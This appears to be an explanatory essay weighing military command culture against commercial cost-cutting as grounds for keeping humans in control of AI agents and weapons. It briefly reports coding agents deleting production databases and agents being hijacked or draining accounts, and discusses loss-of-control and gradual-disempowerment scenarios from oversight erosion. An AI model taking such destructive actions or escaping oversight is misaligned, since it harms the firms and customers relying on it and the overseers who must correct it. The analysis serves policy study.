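# Military command culture versus commercial cost-cutting as reasons to keep humans in control of automated decisions

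## Human decisions in weapons policy and in business AI agents

Armed forces keep people in charge of certain decisions to use force, including some that a machine could make. Firms face a similar choice with AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions themselves, such as writing code or settling a claim. Can we learn anything about firms from a limit on automation that armed forces accepted?

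On one account, people stayed in weapons decisions because of command culture, meaning officers' habits and values about who decides, who answers for the result and how predictable a force must be. Managers worry about blame too, but a firm often saves money by taking a person out of a decision. If this account is right, a rule requiring human control that lasted in the military might not last in a business.

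An autonomy cap is a rule that reserves certain decisions for people, however capable the machine is. Whether armed forces have such a cap depends on their weapons doctrine, meaning the policies, directives and practices that govern how they use weapons. American doctrine is less strict than many people think, including some who work under it.

### Authorization, supervision and review

Human authorization means that a person must approve an action before the machine takes it. Many writers call this a "human in the loop". For example, a remotely operated armed drone may fly itself for hours, but a person in its crew picks the target and releases the missile. In a software company, a coding agent may write a change to the billing system that cannot go live until an engineer approves it.

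Under human supervision, or "human on the loop", a machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. In automatic mode, the Phalanx gun on many warships detects an incoming missile and fires without waiting for a command, but a sailor at the console can halt it. Similarly, a retailer's AI customer-service agent might issue refunds on its own while a manager watches a live display and can switch it off.

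Human review means that a person checks a machine's output, in full or by sample, before or after it takes effect. The South China Morning Post reported that US forces in the war on Iran used Palantir's Maven Smart System to analyse data from many sources and recommend possible operations. An officer who examines those recommendations is carrying out human review, and so is an auditor who rereads fifty of the small claims that an insurer's AI agent settled and paid last week.

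These forms overlap. An officer's check on Maven's output is also authorization if no operation can start until the officer has signed. Supervision depends heavily on time, since a sailor with two seconds to stop a gun has much less power over the outcome than a manager with ten minutes to stop a refund.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main U.S. text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The department issued the first version in November 2012, for reasons that are disputed, and replaced it in January 2023.

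The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous one engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A group may be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a certain model wherever they appear. A homing missile that guides itself after launch can therefore count as semi-autonomous, and so can a weapon that tracks targets, ranks them and times its own fire, as long as a person chooses the target.

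Designers must build both kinds so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive's glossary does not define this phrase, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that it has lacked a clear definition. The wording does not require the judgment to occur at the moment of firing. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get more input from the operator. A commander who switches on an autonomous weapon for one hour over one stretch of sea could plausibly meet that standard without seeing the individual shots.

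For autonomous weapons outside a few exempted classes, the department adds two rounds of senior review. Before formal development, three officials must approve the system: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the forces field it, the system needs new approvals from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The reviewers verify, among other things, that the design leaves room for human judgment, that it accounts for risks to non-targets, that a legal review has taken place, and that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behavior. A weapon may have to go through both rounds again if its algorithms, mission or intended targets change substantially. The officials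 approve a type of weapon for a type of use, not individual strikes.

Four classes skip the senior review, although the directive's other requirements still apply to them:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attack, and that select only materiel (equipment, as opposed to people) as targets;
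- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations, again against materiel only;
- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, as some forms of electronic jamming do.

When Phalanx guards a crewed ship against missiles, it counts as a supervised defensive weapon. Its operators can intervene, but no one has to approve a shot.

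Directive 3000.09 excludes some systems, including mines, unarmed platforms, autonomous systems that are not weapons, and autonomous cyber capabilities. Michael Horowitz, then the director of the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies govern cyber systems and that the department saw no need to add them to the directive. This complicates a comparison with business, because the military systems that most resemble a firm's AI agents are software that acts on other software or does office and supply work, and the directive covers neither.

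The directive does not ban autonomous weapons either. It neither prohibits nor permits any specific type of system, and only sets out when a system needs extra scrutiny, as a writer in Lawfare, a national security law publication, explained. Many people inside the Pentagon also believed autonomous weapons were prohibited, according to a writer in War on the Rocks whose former Pentagon office rewrote the directive. Another writer, in Providence (2024), had lost count of the panels at which a defense official promised that policy would always keep a human in the loop, although policy has never required this. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, said in C4ISRNET's *When should the Pentagon update its rules on autonomous weapons?* that the directive gives the department a process for reviewing weapons but does not settle its overall policy on autonomy and human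 control, including whether a soldier should be in the loop or on it.

The 2023 revision changed little of this. It lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to help officials through the review, but Breaking Defense (2023) found no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) also judged that the new text did not radically change the old one, and it considers the directive an inadequate answer to the ethical and legal problems.

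These rules are policy that binds everyone in the department, but the department can rewrite them, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The law of war binds commanders and operators separately, whatever the machine does. A pending Senate bill would turn parts of the directive into statute. The directive may also change soon. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy* by CSIS, a Washington think tank that wants a broader definition of autonomous weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers a more modest update. The definitions determine which weapons go to senior review, and neither analysis treats them as settled.

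### The nuclear commitments

The American position on nuclear weapons comes much closer to an autonomy cap. In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Department of Defense committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The commitment makes no exception for more capable machines, but it is a policy statement that a later administration may replace.

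Other governments have since endorsed the idea in weaker forms. In September 2024, a summit on military AI in Seoul adopted a declaration in favor of human control and involvement in all actions concerning nuclear weapons use. The declaration was not legally binding, and China did not sign it, as AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reported. Two months later, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). Their understanding is political, with no means of enforcement, and either side can drop it.

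The agreement also seems to have required little of either country. The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said it did not arise from a concern that either country was about to hand its nuclear weapons to AI. Sullivan called it a good place to start. By promising not to do something neither was planning to do, the two governments have shown that they can agree on a principle, but not yet that they would keep to it if it put them at a disadvantage. For firms, what matters is the cost of keeping to such a principle.

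The outcome of the November 2026 talks is less clear. President Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on November 19, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the result on television the next day. In *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, Bessent says the presidents agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by "SI", short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. That would cover far more than nuclear weapons and go beyond anything in Directive 3000.09. But in the same interview, Bessent also described the agreement more narrowly, saying that no major military operation should start without human involvement. The narrower version would allow a commander to order an offensive and let machines choose each target, which the broader version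 might well prohibit.

China's state news agency, Xinhua, gives a different account again. Its article *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should strengthen coordination against the security risks of AI and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The article doesn't mention military decisions or report that Trump agreed with Xi's call for human control. Neither Xinhua nor the Reuters story carried by AsiaOne mentions a written text of the agreement Bessent described. For now, the agreement is known only from reports of what Bessent, a U.S. official, said.

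### What AI agents decide in firms

In late 2026, business agents do the most on their own in software. A coding agent can read a fault report, find the code responsible, write a repair, run the tests and submit the result. Other agents answer customers, match invoices to orders, sort insurance claims, screen job applications or buy advertising space. To reach each result, the agent makes many smaller choices that nobody at the firm thinks of as decisions, such as which file to change or whether a photograph shows the damage a customer describes.

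One of those choices is whether a case is unusual enough to pass to a person. If the agent makes that choice, people authorize only the cases it passes to them. A firm can then truthfully report that people decide all the difficult claims, even though the agent determines which claims count as difficult.

Firms limit AI agents mainly through permissions. A coding agent may be allowed to read everything in a project but need approval before it deletes a database. A refund agent may pay out up to a fixed sum and send larger requests to an employee. These limits can be as strict as military ones, and requiring an engineer to approve each code change is stricter than anything Directive 3000.09 requires for a supervised defensive weapon. They are also easier to undo, because in many trades a manager can raise the refund limit in an afternoon without outside approval.

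The closest business counterpart to the Pentagon's senior review is the sign-off a firm gives before putting an AI agent into service. In both, people assess the system but don't take part in its individual actions. The stakes are usually far lower in business, and a firm can reverse a wrong refund. But when an agent wrongly rejects a job applicant, the applicant may never learn that a machine made the decision, and the firm may never discover the mistake.

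### The military precedent as an argument

The military precedent is the claim that human control in weapons doctrine shows that people can adopt an autonomy cap elsewhere and keep it. Applied to firms, it runs as follows:

1. Weapons doctrine reserves certain decisions for people, even where a machine could take them.
2. Armed forces have kept to that limit although automation offered them advantages.
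3. The motives that led armed forces to accept and keep the limit, or other motives of similar strength, also act on firms that deploy AI agents. **(This is the premise in dispute.)**
4. Therefore firms, too, can adopt an autonomy cap for AI agents and keep to it.

Premise 1 is true of stated policy on nuclear use. It is only weakly true of conventional weapons, for which American doctrine requires some human judgment somewhere in the process and, for certain autonomous weapons, the consent of senior officials. Because the Pentagon does not require a person to approve each action of these weapons, its policy does not support requiring that approval for business agents. Premise 2 depends on the record, and the nuclear understandings cannot settle it because they are too recent and states have given up too little to keep them.

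Premise 3 combines a claim about armed forces with a claim about firms. Critics of the precedent usually hold that officers kept humans in weapons decisions because they valued control, and that firms will remove humans from business decisions because they value savings. Either claim can be true without the other. If law, public pressure or the fear of expensive accidents kept people in weapons decisions, the contrast between officers and managers explains less than it seems to, and the same outside pressures might act on a firm with no command culture.

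## The case that commercial incentives undermine the military precedent

If commanders wanted people in weapons decisions for reasons of their own, they would have kept them there with or without a rule. Their restraint is therefore weak evidence that a similar rule would restrain managers, who can cut costs by removing people. This argument does not require managers to be greedy or careless.

If commanders wanted a limit on automation anyway, we would expect them to keep it whether or not such a limit can hold against the interests of the people under it. In that case, the fact that they kept it should not change anyone's confidence that a limit can hold against those interests, because it is equally likely either way.

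Getting from there to a conclusion about firms takes several steps, and only some of them come with an argument:

1. Commanders kept people in weapons decisions because they themselves wanted them there. (Assumed. This is a claim about history.)
2. A limit that suits the people under it is no evidence about limits that cost them money. (Argued, as above.)
3. Managers' own motives for keeping people are weaker. (Argued in part, from liability law and the cost of review.)
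4. Competition punishes firms that keep people anyway. (Argued, but as a forecast.)
5. Nothing outside the firm, such as a law or an organized protest, makes up the difference. (Mostly assumed.)

If step 1 is false, and commanders acted against their own interests by keeping people in the decision, the military precedent regains much of its strength.

### What commanders want and what managers want

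On this account, commanders want to control their own forces, and a weapon that picks its own targets makes a decision that an officer would otherwise make. Managers like control too, but they have to pay wages for it. If an insurer employs forty people to check claims, its budget includes their salaries every month but doesn't record the control they provide. Replacing them brings an immediate saving that is easy to calculate.

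Even in an army, commanders who want control may not prefer people to machines. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how AI could erode human influence gradually, without a sudden takeover, and they expect governments to automate partly to gain control. Human officials build power bases, take bribes and sometimes challenge authority out of personal conviction, and AI systems would do none of this if someone has managed to control them. A general could reason the same way about lieutenants, in which case the wish for control protected people's role in decisions only while machines were less dependable than soldiers.

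Commanders are also supposed to answer personally for what their forces do. An officer who orders an unlawful strike can lose a command or face a court-martial. In business, limited liability means that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, writes that firms take too little care partly because some are "judgment-proof", meaning that they lack the assets to pay for the harm they might cause. A firm worth $10 million that risks a $100 million accident can lose at most a tenth of that amount. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, argues that insurance can correct some of this. Contracts can also shift losses. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, note that providers of AI agents often disclaim responsibility for consequential damages, which leaves their customers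 with uncompensated losses.

But limited liability does not eliminate liability, as *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out in proposing that AI agents operate through their own limited-liability companies. Courts can sometimes hold the owners liable. Xu and colleagues observe that organizations keep human review or sign-off so that someone remains accountable when an agent makes a costly mistake. This seems much like the motive that the argument attributes only to military officers.

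The legal pressure to keep a person in the process may not last, though. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, considers a company that sells automated tax preparation. Today its directors might need human specialists to check the software's reading of new tax rules to meet their legal duties to the company. Fagan argues that once the software outperforms the specialists, directors could meet those duties by doing little more than checking that it is up to date, much as accountants aren't expected to verify a calculator's results by hand. The directors would still be accountable, but they would no longer have a legal reason to keep a person involved.

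The last motive is predictability. A commander may reject a weapon that is right on average, because one missile fired at the wrong aircraft can kill allies or widen a war. But an insurer that handles 100,000 claims a year with a 2 percent error rate can budget for the roughly 2,000 mistakes it makes.

This tolerance has limits, since business agents also make rare and very expensive mistakes. Xu and colleagues cite cases from 2025 and 2026 in which coding agents deleted production databases, the live data that a business runs on, with a single command. They propose an insurance premium that covers the expected loss and adds a charge for the worst 5 percent of outcomes. A firm that paid such a premium would have a financial reason to value predictability. Using 1,000 records of coding agents at work, the researchers simulated controls that stepped in only when the expected saving exceeded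 the cost. The controls reduced the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases by 72 percent. However, the researchers had to assign the dollar losses by rule because insurers do not yet have a claims history for AI agents.

### When a manager keeps the reviewer

A simple rule shows how these motives combine. It is this reference's own illustration, and all the figures in it are invented. Whoever decides how to run the process keeps a human reviewer if

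**s·e·k·L + v > c**

where

- *s* is the share of the loss borne: the part of the harm from a wrong decision that falls on whoever chose how the decision is made;
- *e* is the machine's error rate;
- *k* is the chance that the reviewer catches an error;
- *L* is the loss from an error that gets through;
- *v* is the value of having a person hold the decision, apart from the errors that person catches;
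- *c* is the cost of the review, including delay.

The product *e·k·L* is the average loss that a reviewer prevents per decision. Multiplying it by *s* gives the part that matters to the person choosing. Being personally answerable raises *s*, and liking to be in control raises *v*.

Suppose an insurer's AI agent decides claims. A human reviewer costs $10 per claim and catches half of the agent's errors, each of which does $5,000 of harm. The manager places no value on human decision for its own sake, so *v* is zero.

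| Error rate (e) | Share of the loss borne (s) | Value of the reviewer to the insurer, per claim | Cost of review | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | $50 | $10 | The reviewer stays |
| 2% | 0.1 | $5 | $10 | The reviewer goes |
| 0.2% | 1 | $5 | $10 | The reviewer goes |

With an error rate of 2 percent, the insurer keeps the reviewer as long as it bears more than a fifth of the loss. If it bears only a tenth, it gains $5 per claim by dismissing the reviewer, while customers and others lose $45. Critics of the precedent have a strong complaint in this case, because the firm saves less than everyone else loses. If a court or regulator made the insurer pay for more of the loss, the insurer would bring the reviewer back.

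No such remedy works when the error rate is 0.2 percent. The insurer already bears the whole loss, and it drops the reviewer because spending $10 to prevent $5 of harm is a bad bargain for everybody. Liability alone would reverse that decision only if penalties were more than twice the harm. The other way to keep the reviewer is to value human decision-making for its own sake. A manager for whom *v* was $6 would keep the reviewer even here, at a net cost of $5 per claim, or $500,000 a year on 100,000 claims. Command culture, if it works as the argument supposes, makes officers willing to accept that kind of loss. As machines improve, more decisions will resemble the last line of the table, so even firms that pay for all the damage they do will have less reason to keep a reviewer.

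An insurer can bear different shares of the loss from two mistakes made by the same agent. If the agent pays a false claim, the insurer loses the money and *s* is 1. If the agent refuses a valid claim, the customer bears the loss, and the insurer gains unless the customer complains, sues or leaves. A manager following the rule might therefore keep people to check payments and let the machine issue refusals alone. The insurer's share of the loss from a wrongful refusal depends on whether the customer finds out about the mistake and pursues it. Limited liability has little effect, since any solvent insurer can pay $5,000.

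Reviewers' attention and skill can also decline. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, review evidence that people who approve one prompt after another stop paying close attention, and that long use of automation weakens the skills they need to notice errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, a shallow check is rational even for someone who means to be careful.

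In the insurance example, if the reviewer's chance of catching an error falls from 50 percent to 10 percent, the value of the review falls from $50 to $10 and no longer exceeds its cost, even for an insurer that bears the whole loss. A firm may cause this drop itself by giving one person hundreds of claims a day to approve, and then correctly conclude that the review is not worth its cost.

The amount of human review a firm has to pay for also depends on the system it uses. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 percent reliability, one needed a human review rate of 39.2 percent and the other 29.6 percent. If those rates are shares of cases, the difference at a hypothetical $10 per review is $9,600 for every 10,000 cases. A firm might save a good part of its oversight bill by choosing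 a different agent, without abandoning oversight.

Two published formulas for the same problem resemble this one but have no term for *v*. Xu and colleagues show that an intervention is worthwhile exactly when it avoids at least as much loss as it adds in control cost. They count only losses claimable under an insurance contract, so harm to a stranger without a claim is left out, as it is when *s* is low. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) adds the cost of the decisions an agent makes alone, the higher cost of those it passes to a person, and a penalty for the agent's mistakes. An engineer who used either formula to design a claims system would give no weight to a person's authority over the decision, and would keep people only to catch errors.

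### The same rule on a warship

Suppose a ship's defensive system identifies incoming missiles and an officer must authorize each shot. The system picks a wrong target in 0.1 percent of engagements, the officer catches half of those errors, and each uncaught error costs $100 million. The commander treats the entire loss as personal, so *s* is 1. On average the officer prevents $50,000 of harm per engagement, a thousand times what the reviewer was worth in the best insurance case.

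However, authorization takes time. If the delay adds a 0.01 percent risk of losing a $2 billion ship, the expected loss is $200,000 per engagement. The commander also automates unless having a person make the decision is worth more than $150,000 each time.

The result would reverse, and the officer would stay, if a wrong shot cost more than $400 million, as it might if the target were a full airliner, or if the delay added a risk below 0.0025 percent. So the example is not evidence of what real commanders do, but it shows that full answerability is not enough to keep a person in the decision when waiting is dangerous.

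If armed forces kept people in control mainly where delay did little harm, their record is little evidence of what any organization would do where delay did serious harm, which supports the case against the precedent. But it would also mean that officers and managers weigh the same considerations, which weakens the case because the two cultures would differ less than it supposes. Some businesses would keep human checks for the same reason. Suppose a company's AI agent prepares a $50 million bank transfer. With the warship's error rate and catch rate, a second look by a person is worth $25,000. The company would lose its own money if the transfer were wrong, and an hour's delay rarely matters, so even a manager with no attachment to human control would pay for the check.

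### What competition adds

Competition could take away the manager's freedom to choose, because a firm that values human decisions for their own sake has to pay for them while its rivals do not. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) made this argument before AI agents did much commercial work. Its two main premises are that natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior and that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development because competition weakens safety measures.

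The passage most relevant to reviewers is a story that Hendrycks calls hypothetical. In it, human overseers check an AI system's output carefully at first. After months or years in which the system needs no correction, the company removes the oversight to be more efficient. Companies and countries that resist the trend lose out to those that follow it.

A long run without corrections may mean that the error rate has fallen, in which case removing the reviewer makes sense under the rule above, or that the reviewer has stopped paying attention. A manager who looks only at the number of corrections cannot tell which has happened and will dismiss the reviewer in either case.

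Hendrycks does offer some history in support. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. Later deep learning systems performed better but were far harder to understand, a change Hendrycks attributes to competition. This is evidence that developers gave up transparency for performance, but it is weaker evidence about whether an insurer or a bank will give up its reviewers, because that is a different choice made by different people.

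Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar forecast without relying on natural selection among AI systems. They argue that people have kept some influence over the economy partly because it needs their work, and that firms that keep strict human oversight would probably fall behind those that hand over substantial control, perhaps until they could no longer compete. They point to several pressures besides speed. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers pay social contributions and follow wage and safety rules for people, but faced few equivalents for AI when the paper appeared in early 2025. Firms that expect to automate a task also stop training people to do it. A firm that trains no new claims specialists will eventually have nobody able to catch the agent's errors.

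Neither paper measures how large the disadvantage would be. If the insurer's claims average $5,000, a $10 review adds 0.2 percent to the cost of each one, and few customers would change insurers over the difference in price. The disadvantage is larger for a software company if its coding agent can finish a change in ten minutes but the change then waits a day for an engineer's approval. A rival that skips the approval can release many versions in that time. Competition should therefore lead companies to remove reviewers first where they slow the product down, and companies may keep them for a long time where they add only a small cost.

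Competition can also reward care. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply to Hendrycks that aviation and nuclear power both became safer in competitive conditions. Passengers wanted safe flights, regulators set standards, and airlines that failed paid heavily. After the bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 revealed serious security failures, costly settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI is harder to regulate, because it has so many uses and engineers understand its workings less well. The comparison is also weaker for claims handling, because buyers can reward safety only when they can see it. Everyone hears about a plane crash, but a customer whose valid claim an agent has refused may think the refusal was correct.

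Much of the dispute between Hendrycks and his critics is about whether AI systems will become selfish, but the commercial argument doesn't depend on that. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that people select AI for usefulness, which makes it submissive and eager to please instead of domineering. If this is right, managers will feel safe leaving AI unsupervised because it is useful and obedient.

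Both forecasts also apply to governments, so they are hard to cite as evidence that firms differ from armies. Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that rely on people for defense to be at a disadvantage against those that give AI more power. Hendrycks imagines leaders who face certain defeat unless they give their AI weapons more autonomy, which carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of them. If autonomy would otherwise bring victory, the gamble looks rational unless the leaders consider losing control more than ten times as bad as losing the war, and people who see a war as a fight for survival may not. On this view, human control of weapons is temporary. Command culture would only delay the change, and the military precedent would fail for firms because it would eventually fail for armies too.

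Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds the forecast by Kulveit and colleagues weakest in its step from incentive to outcome. Jedlička objects that every feedback loop in the forecast strengthens the trend, and that society slides toward disaster without meaningful opposition. Real societies contain people who organize against changes that hurt them. Kulveit and colleagues do anticipate resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Hendrycks concedes that coordination could stop the process, though he thinks it would have to be on an unprecedented scale. A much smaller effort might be enough for some decisions. If every insurer in a market has to pay for the $10 review, none loses business to another by keeping it.

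## The case that the military precedent still applies

Defenders of the military precedent can answer the commercial argument in three ways. Armed forces had strong reasons to automate, so they may have given something up by keeping humans in control. Firms could be made legally responsible for their agents, much as officers are responsible for their troops. Firms also lose money when agents behave unpredictably, so managers have a reason to want control too.

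### Pressure on armed forces to automate

According to the commercial argument, human control suited commanders and had few drawbacks for them. ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation), an advocacy group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, describes the drawbacks it can have. Sensors send a modern headquarters more data than its staff can sort, and the Pentagon built Maven partly to relieve analysts who had more drone video than they could watch. A force that observes, decides and acts faster than its enemy has an advantage. ARI considers jamming the strongest case for autonomy. If an enemy cuts the link to a weapon that needs a person's approval for each shot, the weapon can no longer fire, while an autonomous one continues its mission.

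If armed forces kept people in decisions despite pressure to remove them, their record is evidence that a cap on automation can hold. As an invented example, suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a cap can hold against the interests of the people under it. Suppose also that an armed force under strong pressure has an 80 percent chance of keeping its cap if caps can hold, and a 20 percent chance if they can't. On learning that the force kept its cap, the observer should raise the estimate from 50 to 80 percent. Critics of the precedent think there was no such pressure. If they are right, the force would have kept the cap in either case, and the estimate should stay at 50 percent.

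Hidden failures also weaken the evidence. Suppose half of the caps that fail are hidden failures, in which an operator still presses the button but no longer weighs the decision. A cap would then look intact 90 percent of the time if caps can hold and 60 percent of the time if they can't. The observer's estimate of the chance that caps can hold should therefore rise only to 60 percent.

So the reply holds only if the military's restraint was real and the pressure on it was comparable to what firms face. ARI gives reasons to doubt the restraint. Besides Phalanx, it lists the Navy's Aegis system, the Army's Patriot and loitering munitions of the Harpy class (drones that circle until they find a target) as weapons that can engage targets without a person approving each shot. ARI expects people who only supervise to become rubber stamps, because they trust the machine too much and have too little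 time. It also notes that the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, wants the department to adopt AI at "wartime speed". ARI is arguing for legislation, so it has a reason to stress the weaknesses of current practice. But the weapons it lists have been in service for years, which suggests that armed forces stopped requiring human approval in some of the situations where delay was most dangerous.

The pressure to automate is hard to compare because insurers and armed forces face it at different times. An insurer pays its reviewers every month and sees the possible saving in every budget. Slow decisions hurt an armed force mainly in combat, and many units go years without any. A military cap on automated decisions can therefore last for decades without a serious test. When that test comes, it is harsher than anything an insurer faces, because the force may lose a battle. The most useful evidence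 for the precedent would be an armed force at war that accepted losses rather than let a machine decide.

Even that case would show only that a rule can survive pressure when officers also believe in it, and a firm's managers might not. Defenders of the precedent need something else that would make managers keep to the rule under pressure, as command culture does for officers, and the obvious candidate is law.

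### Answerability by law

According to this reply, the military rule can apply to firms even if they don't share the military's motive for it. Officers answer for what their forces do, and a legislature can make firms answer for what their agents do. In the decision rule, this would raise *s*, the share of the loss that the firm bears.

Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed someone may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". For example, an insurer whose AI agent wrongly refuses a claim cannot defend itself by saying that the agent decided alone. Baker Botts, a law firm, calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

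A firm may still escape liability in other ways, because the section lets defendants present evidence about causation and foreseeability. Foreseeability matters a great deal for AI agents. When the bill was before the legislature, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) warned that autonomous systems can behave in ways their developers and users cannot foresee, and that courts may struggle to apply rules built on foreseeability and blame. A firm whose agent did something bizarre can no longer blame the agent, but it can still argue that nobody could have expected the behavior. The law removes one way *s* could fall, but does not raise it all the way to 1.

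A partial increase in a firm's liability can be enough to keep a human reviewer in place. In the insurance example, the firm with a 2 percent error rate keeps its reviewer once it bears more than a fifth of the loss. At a 0.2 percent error rate, it would not keep the reviewer even if it bore the full loss.

A legislature could deal with that case by requiring the review directly. Suppose a regulator audits 2 percent of claims and fines the insurer $1,000 for each audited claim that no person approved. Skipping a $10 review would cost the insurer $20 on average, however accurate its agent was. But a clerk could satisfy this rule by clicking through 600 claims a day with little attention, so the regulator would also have to check how people review. The record of imposed rules in aviation and other trades is evidence about whether regulators can do this.

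An officer also answers in person, whereas a firm's liability falls on the company. If an injured customer wins damages from an insurer, the company pays, and the manager who dismissed the reviewers may have collected a bonus and left. The *s* in the decision rule belongs to whoever chose how the decision is made. Managers would have an officer's motive only if the law held them personally liable or the company passed the loss on to them through their pay.

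This reply may well be right about firms, but the military precedent gives it little support. The Pentagon wrote Directive 3000.09 for itself and can waive parts of it. ARI is still asking Congress to require by statute that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the requirement, and defensive systems that must react immediately would be exempt. A law to keep people involved in business decisions would therefore be the kind of outside rule that ARI thinks the armed forces still lack. The evidence that such rules work has to come mostly from regulated industries.

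### Firms' own reasons to want control

An agent that behaves unpredictably can lose a firm its customers, its secrets or a lawsuit. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, February 2025) describes how an agent with access to a bank account could drain it. An agent that handles sensitive data could pass it on even if the person who set its goals meant no harm, and an attacker could hijack an agent to get into connected systems. The paper adds that technology companies had held back agents that could buy things on their own, because of the danger to bank accounts.

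That restraint is what this reply predicts, but it did not last. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that by December 2026 OpenAI was selling a personal agent that can make purchases through the accounts its users connect. Perhaps the agents had become safer by then, in which case the companies behaved sensibly, but their caution was still temporary.

Reputation might be a more durable motive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that when recruits tell rival companies they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, the rivals become much more interested in it. Customers sometimes have the same effect, he says. Amodei says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He also concedes that commercial competition driving a "race to the bottom" is "very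 real".

The essay commits Anthropic to waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and a first small step. He wants a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026), in *AI*, so Anthropic is prepared to wait on its own for about a sixth to a quarter of that time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 kilometers an hour to 85.

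The gap is what one would expect if a firm's own motives produce some restraint and a rule that also binds its rivals produces more. However, a waiting period is not human authorization, and Anthropic may have reasons other than competition for starting small. Parekh reports that the company's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after the announcement, which also included a delay of at least six weeks to its next model.

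The larger problem with this reply is that a firm can want control over an agent without wanting a person involved in the agent's decisions. It can restrict the agent's permissions, test it for longer, or run a second program to monitor it. Where those methods are cheaper than a human reviewer and work about as well, a manager who cares only about control will choose them. The desire for control also extends only to losses the firm itself bears, so it does little to protect a customer whose claim is wrongly refused.

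### What the 1980 false alarm supports

Mitchell and her co-authors also use the military precedent directly. They argue that the risks to people grow as users give up more control, and that semi-autonomous systems, which keep some human control, offer a better balance of benefit and risk. They conclude with nuclear history, which they call "a sobering lesson about the risks of ceding human control to autonomous systems". In 1980, they write, computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading toward North America. Crews ran to their bombers, and command posts prepared to fight. The researchers write that "only human cross-verification between different warning systems" exposed the error.

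The computers in this incident had no authority to launch missiles. They gave a warning, and people checked it. The incident shows what might have happened if someone had connected the warning system to the missiles. That is a good reason not to connect them, but it is an inference about an autonomous system that did not exist.

The wording also suggests that the check worked because people compared different warning systems, which gave them information that did not come from the faulty one. A claims reviewer who reads only the agent's summary of a case has no such second source and may approve a mistake that the summary doesn't show. For business agents, the best lesson of 1980 may be that reviewers need independent evidence. The example is weaker evidence that the reviewer has to be a person, since a program could also compare two warning systems and report that they disagree.

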